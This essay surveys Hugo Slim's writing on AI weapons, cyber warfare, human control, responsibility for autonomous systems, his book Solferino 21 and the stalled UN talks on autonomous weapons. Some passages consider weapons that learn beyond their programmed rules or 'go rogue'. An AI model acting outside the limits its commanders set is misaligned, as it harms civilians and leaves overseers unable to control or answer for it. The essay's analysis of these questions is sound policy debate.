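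In Delhi, Slim used the Bhagavad Gita, the Hindu scripture that opens on a battlefield, as an example of second thoughts in war. The warrior Arjuna sees relatives and teachers in the opposing army, and compassion makes him drop his bow. Slim asked how anyone could rely on a machine for such an "autonomous humanitarian pause". It is a good question to put to an engineer, but Slim left out that Krishna then persuades Arjuna to fight. The story therefore also shows that when compassion gives a soldier a chance to stop, someone else can talk him out of it.

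Enemark, in *Written Evidence (AIW0004)*, a submission to the UK Parliament, describes a debate in which the two sides don't address each other's arguments. Supporters of autonomy generally promise better outcomes, while opponents usually insist that only human moral agency can restrain weapons enough. Slim seems to belong with the opponents, though he takes outcomes seriously. He admitted to the Delhi audience that machines might sometimes obey the law better, then immediately said that human autonomy is precious and that people shouldn't give it away too easily.

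Speed is a more practical problem. Even with a human officially in charge, the machine may learn and decide faster than the human can follow. The ICRC suggested in its June paper that armies may need systems that inform decisions at "human speed". This would slow decisions down, and an army that expects its enemy to use faster machines has a reason to refuse.

### What human control would mean

Slim ended the November article by promising another that would offer some optimism and discuss law and "human control" as the best guides to using AI and cyber responsibly. Six days earlier, he had told students at Columbia University that keeping human control was the key policy for high-tech weapons, as Kosher (2019) reported. At Georgetown the following February, he explained that this meant that while these weapons are operating, human command must always be able "to set the scope of their activities".

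This is looser than having a person approve each target. It suits fast machines because a commander can set the area, the hours and the kinds of target without keeping up with every decision. Officers control troops the same way. A general tells a battalion where to go and what to leave alone, rather than guiding its every move as a warrior guides a sword. Slim's version of human control therefore already treats the machines a little like combatants.

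Other writers have also found the phrase hard to define. *Rethinking Meaningful Human Control* (2020), a law article, finds the requirement that a human operator control a weapon's effects deeply embedded in the laws of war, and sees machine learning as a challenge to it. But people can accept the requirement and disagree about what meets it. Davidovic (2025), in *Rethinking human roles in AI warfare*, argues that humans can control AI weapons in various ways and that policymakers need a careful classification of these ways. A post on the ICRC's blog, *Autonomous control is human control*, argues for the view in its title, under which Slim's learning weapon would still be under human control. It suggests that anyone who wants a minimum of human involvement for other reasons, such as fear that wars without soldiers will be easier to start, should consider making it a separate requirement.

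### Cyber attacks

Slim thought autonomy, judgement and speed would also cause problems in cyber warfare, where attackers break into enemy computer systems to pause, repurpose or destroy them. Civilians face a further danger there because health care, water, energy and banking all depend on computers. He wrote that one precise attack could "switch off" a whole society in seconds.

He gave no example of an attack on that scale, and he sounded calmer when he spoke to GJIA three months later. He said that cutting off a whole city's electricity would be disproportionate and indiscriminate, but that a cyber attack can obey the Geneva Conventions and may even be more precise than other methods. The two statements are compatible, since an attack can hit its target exactly and still do enormous harm if the target is the power grid. A red cross on a hospital roof works because a pilot can see it,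 and at Georgetown he also asked how anyone could put one on a hospital in cyberspace.

Slim also worried that armies could monitor millions of people at once and let a machine help decide whom to detain, conscript or deport. This concern is closer to his earlier work than robot weapons are, because forced movement is one of the kinds of civilian suffering he described in *Killing Civilians*. He had worked on the idea in a paper on the "individualisation" of the civilian, which he gave at Edinburgh University in 2019. He mentioned the paper in a reply to a reader on the ICRC's blog, but said he had lost it.

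Victims of cyber attacks often can't tell who attacked them, and those who can may keep quiet because an accusation could reveal their own position in the network. Slim told GJIA that if cyber warfare stays anonymous, commanders' responsibilities "can evaporate", and he suggested rules requiring attackers to identify themselves. The idea has a precedent in uniforms, which soldiers wear for a similar reason. But Slim also said at Georgetown that cyber attackers seem to need anonymity especially badly, and a state that needs it has little reason to sign such rules.

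### Hybrid humanity

In July 2019 Slim wrote a more speculative essay, *The Power of Humanity*, for the ICRC's blog ahead of a Red Cross and Red Crescent conference that December. Following the historian Bruce Mazlish, he separated three meanings of "humanity": the human species, the kindness people show one another, and a global identity everyone could share. Aid workers use the second meaning when they speak of the principle of humanity.

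Slim argued that people always function in combination with something else. They merge with spears, horses, cars and vaccines, and he called the result hybrid humanity. A lion, he wrote, could easily beat a human who had no such help. He expected AI and biotechnology to change people far more than horses had. Some of his forecasts are extravagant, such as grandchildren who live forever and hold conversations in a hundred places at once as holograms or humanoid drones.

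Slim's idea of hybrid humanity doesn't fit easily with his idea of a non-human combatant. If a rider and a horse fight as one hybrid, then so do a drone and the people who programmed and launched it, and the combatant is the combination. A horse has a mind of its own and sometimes bolts, but cavalry officers didn't have to decide whether it was a soldier. Slim used both ideas in the November article, a few paragraphs apart, without connecting them.

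He also thought the principle of humanity was too narrow, because it requires kindness only towards people, and he wanted to extend it to animals and plants. In future, he wrote, it may also have to cover robots and AI, because these could come to have "consciousness, feelings and rights" as they merge with humans. This conflates two reasons for treating a machine well. A machine that could suffer would deserve care for its own sake, whereas doctors look after a pacemaker for the patient's sake, however closely it has merged with the patient's body. Slim doesn't explain how anyone could tell whether a machine had feelings.

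Slim was open about how unfinished his ideas were. When a reader queried the odd phrase "non-human machine", he replied that he had been trying to say "human-like (but not human) machine", and that it was all still quite complicated to him. Another reader predicted that people would give rights to machines made in their own image while continuing to abuse animals. Slim had partly answered that objection in the essay, where he said there may be even less time to work out how to treat animals and the environment than how to treat machines.

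### Who is responsible

The ICRC's June paper, published between the Canberra lecture and the July essay, is much more definite. It describes machines as inanimate objects and tools, and repeats Google's statement that they will never bring "a genuine humanity" to their interactions, however well they imitate it. Combatants have to make the judgements that distinction, proportionality and precaution require, and the ICRC holds that they can't transfer this responsibility to a machine or an algorithm.

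Slim was head of policy at the time, and his essay links to the paper at the end. He agreed with the paper that governments should check new weapons against the law and keep humans in control. He went further, suggesting that a machine might have responsibility of its own and that people might one day owe it humane treatment. He was asking about machines that might exist, while the paper dealt with duties that armies already have. Even so, his audiences could easily have taken the speculation for policy. The ICRC published the Canberra lecture on its website as a "statement". Astro AWANI printed his ICRC title under the November article, with a disclaimer that separated his views from the broadcaster's but not from the ICRC's.

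The ICRC has since moved towards bans. In 2019 it asked states to work out the practical elements of human control, such as supervision, predictability and limits on where and for how long a weapon operates. In 2023 its director general, Robert Mardini, voiced concern that military technology was in some cases advancing faster than governments' ability to agree on rules (ICRC 2023), much as Slim had complained in Canberra. The ICRC now wants a binding treaty that would prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and restrict all others, including the missile defences that warships already use.

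The ICRC's case against autonomous weapons that target people rests partly on a comparison with landmines. A machine will struggle to tell whether someone is surrendering or wounded. Armies could in theory use anti-personnel mines lawfully, but the ICRC finds that they overwhelmingly don't. It therefore treats the most dangerous autonomous weapons much as it treats mines, and doesn't need to decide whether these weapons are combatants. As in 2019, it holds that humans remain legally responsible for decisions to use force.

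Slim's phrase is a useful warning that software may be taking a decision that soldiers used to take, but classifying a weapon as a combatant blurs responsibility. Human combatants have duties under the law and can stand trial for war crimes. No court can try a machine, so nobody bears its share of the blame. In its paper, the ICRC warns of a "moral buffer", the risk that people will pass their responsibility to the system. An officer could do this by saying that a combatant made the choice.

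In Slim's defence, commanders already answer for the human combatants under them, so calling a machine a combatant wouldn't automatically excuse the officer who sent it out. But a court can't try a machine that kills civilians against lawful orders, as it could a soldier, which leaves only the officer and the people who built the machine.

Slim had a better tool in *Humanitarian Ethics*, where he judged an aid agency by its intention, knowledge, capacity and efforts to limit harm. Those criteria apply just as well to an officer who launches a learning drone over a town. The officer may have meant to hit only tanks, but knew that nobody could predict what the drone would learn. The officer could have kept it over open desert or set it to shut down after an hour, but did neither. Most of the blame for any civilian deaths then falls on the officer, whether the drone counts as a weapon, a trap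 or a combatant.

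## Computerised warfare in Solferino 21, and the work since

Hurst was due to publish *Solferino 21* on 27 January 2022, and a panel in Oxford was due to discuss it on 22 February, according to the Oxford Changing Character of War Centre's *Book Launch*. Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine two days later, and the war was the first test of Slim's forecasts.

Slim wrote the book at ELAC, where he led a project with Nicholas Barker and Moshe Ben Hamo Yeger. The ICRC and the Red Cross societies of Germany, Norway and Britain paid for it. According to ELAC's *Solferino 21*, the team's introduction to the project, it marked 160 years since Dunant published *A Memory of Solferino* (1862), the book that inspired the Red Cross movement and the first Geneva Convention. Slim wanted to know how well Dunant's ideas had kept up with war, and what the next ten years might bring. According to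 *Solferino 21*, Piedrahíta-Ramírez's 2022 review in the Colombian journal Co-herencia, Slim had also planned to assess aid work on the ground, but the covid-19 pandemic got in the way. The book has three parts, on warfare, civilians and humanitarians.

### What computers change

In ELAC's *Warfare today and tomorrow*, Slim's team lists ten features of war since 2000. There were wars in 54 of the world's 193 countries. Most were militarily small, and many were long civil wars with coalitions of many parties on each side. The team thinks that only computerised warfare, meaning war run through digital systems, AI and cyber operations, brings "real novelty", and that the other nine features have precedents.

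Computerised warfare contrasts with industrial warfare, in which factories make tanks, planes and shells for people to drive, fly and fire. The team describes today's fighting machines as "systems of systems" that work with a speed and precision well beyond what their individual operators understand. AI therefore challenges human autonomy, and computers also extend war into outer space and cyberspace.

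Another feature on the team's list is that billions of people now watch wars or take part in them through their phones. The team compares them to the picnic parties that watched battles from the hills in Dunant's day, but the feature looks newer than that, because someone with a phone can now send the artillery a photograph of its target. This feature depends on computers too, so it supports the team's main claim even though the team counts it separately.

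AI can change how an army fights without firing a weapon. The team describes surveillance software that works as a "recommender system", giving commanders tactical advice in real time. Suppose such a system combines drone footage, intercepted calls and phone locations, and lists ten buildings that may hold enemy fighters, with the most likely first. The commander can reject any of them, but may not have time to check the evidence for all ten before the fighters move, and never sees the buildings the software left out.

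Recommender systems may be harder to regulate than robot weapons. A human still approves each attack, so an army could use such a system without breaking a ban on autonomous weapons, even if the human approves whatever the system ranks first.

The team also suggests that some weapons may be reaching "functional moral autonomy", because they make ethical decisions on their own. The autonomy is "functional" in that a weapon could do the job of a moral decision-maker without understanding morality. In the book, Slim gives an example that Green, an adviser to Oxfam, quoted in a review for the London School of Economics. Enemy fire hits a largely autonomous "warbot", which begins to lose control and must crash into either a school or a busy supermarket.

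If programmers told the warbot to steer towards the fewest people, they made the moral decision months earlier and the machine only counts. The case that the warbot has moral autonomy is stronger if it learned for itself how to weigh children against shoppers. Even then, the most important decision may have been the commander's decision to send a machine that could fall out of the sky over a town.

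### The phone as a battlefield

Slim's team expects war to spread from land, sea and air into outer space, cyberspace and what the team calls personal space, meaning people's bodies and private lives. Outer space is already the military's "back office", and armies may come to fight there as well.

The team predicts that soldiers will use augmented-reality headsets, digital implants, exoskeletons, and drugs that increase stamina or reduce fear. This is close to the "hybrid humanity" of Slim's 2019 essay, with implants in place of the horse. War reaches civilians through phones, laptops and other connected devices. Slim calls people who live this way "digital civilians".

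Computerised warfare could harm a shopkeeper in a town near a front line without a soldier entering the town. Her phone might show her a false message about a safe road out. A cyber attack on her bank could stop her paying suppliers, and strangers could threaten her online because she posted a video of a burning school. The enemy could also find her by locating her phone, and might then fire an ordinary shell at her.

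Personal space overlaps with cyberspace, since the attack on the shopkeeper's bank belongs to both. Personal space is more a reminder of who gets hurt than a separate place to fight. ELAC's *Civilian experience of war* says that most people experience war "as poverty not violence". On that view, digital civilians are probably harmed more often by a wage or an aid payment that never arrives than by a missile that follows a phone signal.

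The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes how smartphones have empowered civilian informants, whom armies used to deal with only as occasional spies. If the shopkeeper photographs enemy tanks and sends their position to her own army for an attack, that can count as taking a direct part in the fighting, and she would lose the law's protection while she does it. So the phone makes her easier to hurt and her legal status less clear. Slim's old argument that mercy shouldn't depend on a civilian's innocence would still apply to her, but it is unlikely to persuade a tank commander under fire.

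In *Imagining people, targeting phones*, Markussen and Martins (2026) study phones as tactical targets and find that phones enable violence and domination but also creative resistance. This supports Slim's choice of example. It also suggests that aid workers can't protect digital civilians just by telling them to switch off their phones, because they may also rely on them for news, money and help.

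### The 2022 list of ethical problems

In 2019 Slim named autonomy, judgement and speed as three challenges of AI weapons. His team's website lists judgement, responsibility and human authenticity.

Judgement is on both lists, but the team's question about it is narrower. In 2019 Slim asked whether a learning machine would keep to the rules its programmers had built in. The team asks how anyone can be sure that programmers build the rules in at all. Slim's question is better, because an army can inspect a weapon before it leaves the factory but may have much more trouble finding out what it has learned since.

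Autonomy is no longer a separate item, but the team still raises it when introducing the new list, saying it is unclear whether such machines are still weapons or have become non-human combatants. It quotes Kenneth Payne's claim in *I, Warbot* that earlier weapons "were tools, whereas AI is an agent". Speed has also been dropped from the list, although the team mentions the extraordinary speed of these systems elsewhere on the same page. The omission is a pity, because speed makes it hard for the commander with ten buildings to exercise any real control.

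The team asks whether the military, the manufacturer, the machine or some combination should answer for a weapon that "goes rogue". It raises the possibility of "hybrid liability", which would begin to recognise non-human responsibility alongside human responsibility. Part of this is sensible, because if a faulty sensor makes a drone mistake a bus for a tank, the manufacturer should probably share the blame with the army.

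The machine's own share of responsibility is harder to make sense of. A drone differs from a company, which courts already hold responsible even though it isn't human, because a company has money to lose and directors who want to keep it. If the law made a drone's owner pay on its behalf, the responsibility would still be the owner's.

Under the new item, human authenticity, the team asks whether the true significance of war and suffering will diminish if humans no longer do the killing directly. It can't diminish much for the victims, who die either way. Artillery crews and bomber pilots have also long killed people they never saw, so distance from the killing isn't new. The worry makes more sense for the country that sends the machines. If none of its own soldiers have to kill or die in a war, its leaders may find the war easier to start and its voters may find it easier to ignore.

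### Big war and old war

Slim expected a return of "big war" between Great Powers, very different from the small, lopsided wars of the previous twenty years. His team described this as a risk and said all the Great Powers were preparing for large-scale conflict. A reviewer for Just Security, writing in 2022 as Russian forces were besieging Ukrainian cities, thought the warning could "hardly be timelier".

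Slim was right that armies would fight on a large scale again. The war in Ukraine has also lasted. The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026) carries a photograph of a Ukrainian strike drone near the front line that October. But the war is between a Great Power and a smaller neighbour with Western support, which isn't quite the clash between equals that his team had in mind.

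The war in Ukraine suggests that armies are adding computers to industrial warfare rather than replacing it. This differs from the publisher's description of *Solferino 21* (Hurst, 2024), according to which the world is passing from industrial to computerised warfare. The Just Security reviewer's list of Russian actions in 2022 included bombing, sieges, mass executions, forced deportations and the blocking of ports, all of which a general in 1942 would have recognised. The combination is worse for civilians than a complete change from one to the other, because they face both.

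The forecast about AI weapons has proved more accurate. Slim's team thought it highly likely that states would design and use new technology before they had agreed on rules for it. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that countries are already developing and using weapons that can select and attack targets without human intervention. Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026) cites campaigners who say that armies have tested or used such weapons in Ukraine and Gaza. The Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2026.

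### Where the treaty talks stand

States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, which in practice gives each a veto. Slim's team noted that the member states had decided in December 2021 not to pursue a new treaty.

In 2023 states gave a group of government experts a three-year mandate to continue the talks. By September 2025 a group of 42 states had said they were ready to negotiate, according to Stop Killer Robots (2025), which campaigns for a treaty. The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, their chair told a United Nations meeting. A conference that November was to decide what to do next.

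*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) follows the drafting almost hour by hour. Løvold clearly wants a treaty, but the changes in wording are revealing whatever one's view. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, delegates had put all the operative parts in square brackets to mark them as not agreed. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the draft wording was to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to those words. By 3:30 a.m., "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone.

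The conference announced that deal an hour later, on 21 November. The experts will report back in 2028 on an instrument that could be binding or optional. Russia had blocked formal negotiations all week, and the United States had proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. According to Stanciuc, two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel had also resisted binding rules. The ICRC (2026), which had asked for binding rules within a year, said it regretted the failure to agree a clear mandate to negotiate them.

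Løvold concludes that states serious about rules will have to pursue them outside the convention. Willing states negotiated the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines that way, but the United States, Russia and China never joined it. No treaty on autonomous weapons that all three would sign is on offer. One without them would leave out much of the development it was meant to control, though it might still make the weapons less acceptable.

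### What reviewers thought

Green called the book "superb (if a bit uneven)" and liked the part on warfare best. He found the part on civilians the weakest, although Slim had already written a whole book about them. He thought Slim described a world of civilians and aid agencies, with little about politics, religious organisations, diasporas or violence by civilians themselves. That criticism is also fair for digital civilians, because the people who spread hatred or pass on targets through their phones are often civilians.

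Piedrahíta-Ramírez was more impressed by Slim's use of figures. Slim argues that today's wars kill fewer people than those of the twentieth century, and that people often exaggerate the ratio of civilian to military deaths. He also thinks that aid agencies talk so much about women and children that they overlook men. The reviewer found the third part, on aid, the most provocative and wanted more of it.

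In that part Slim praises the aid system for saving many lives but finds it "increasingly ambitious, complicated, expensive and utopian". He wants aid to reach people everywhere, through national institutions where possible, and in simple forms such as cash and small grants. He also questions whether neutral aid is enough. The ICRC helped pay for the book and is unlikely to have welcomed all of these views, so the funding doesn't seem to have made Slim timid.

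The Just Security reviewer admired the book but thought it "highly unlikely" that the Battle of Solferino was a tipping point that changed the character of war, as Slim presents it. Slim uses Solferino as a parallel for a tipping point today, so the criticism also affects his forecasts. If the battle didn't change the character of war in 1859, the parallel gives no reason to think that it is changing now, and the case for computerised warfare has to rest on present evidence.

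### From war to climate

Slim appears to have said little in public about AI since *Solferino 21*. He told Trumanitarian, a podcast about aid, that he had "shifted from war to climate" and was writing the book that became *Humanitarianism 2.0: New Ethics for the Climate Emergency* (2024), which also considers non-human life.

His interest in other species goes back at least to his 2019 essay, in which he wanted the principle of humanity to cover animals and plants, and perhaps one day robots. At a roundtable on *Solferino 21* at PRIO, the peace research institute in Oslo, one question was whether that principle could withstand the criticism that it puts humans at the centre of everything. He has since worked much more on animals and plants than on robots.

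On the podcast, Slim explained how climate change had altered his view of need. He said aid workers should concentrate on saving lives and supporting people until they can manage on their own, and leave wider prosperity and human rights to others. He proposed seven criteria for deciding whom to help. The first two, urgency and people's differing ability to cope, are similar to what agencies already do. Two of the others, future need and closeness, are more controversial.

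Counting future need means including people whom a disaster may hit in ten or fifteen years. An agency that builds cyclone shelters in Bangladesh can't spend that money on clinics elsewhere, and Slim accepted that its staff may drive past sick people on their way to plant trees. The host, Lars Peter Nissen, asked how this fitted with his advice to do less. Slim replied cheerfully that nobody should expect him to be too consistent. The case for the shelters is reasonable, though, because storms tend to hit the same coasts again and a shelter can save lives each time.

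The argument is hard to apply to non-human life. A mangrove forest that shields a village from storms can be considered for aid money because it helps the villagers. But if the forest matters for its own sake, someone has to weigh it against a hungry family, and need alone doesn't provide a common scale for comparing them.

Closeness means that people may put those near to them first. Slim said that if he were injured in an earthquake, he would expect Nissen to run past him to get to the school Nissen's children attend. He used the same reasoning to defend Europe's generosity to Ukraine, and suggested that the West, China, India and others should each take responsibility for the regions where they have influence and reach. Nissen objected that this would divide the world into "your crisis and our crisis", and Slim said that was exactly what he meant.

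This is very different from his position in 2005, when he complained that aid followed a "political geography" instead of a moral one. The earthquake example doesn't justify the change. Parents have special duties to their own children, but governments set up foreign aid budgets to help strangers. If each power looks after its own sphere, people in a country that no power cares about will get very little, which was his original complaint.

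Slim's current work on humanitarian diplomacy returns to what he did at the ICRC. In a University of Oxford seminar, he traced its long history and examined how governments, UN agencies and charities define it now that they all run training courses in it. Slim told Zhou in April 2026 that humanitarian funding had fallen by roughly 35 percent. The United States had closed its aid agency, and Germany, Switzerland and Britain had moved money from aid to defence because of the war in Ukraine.
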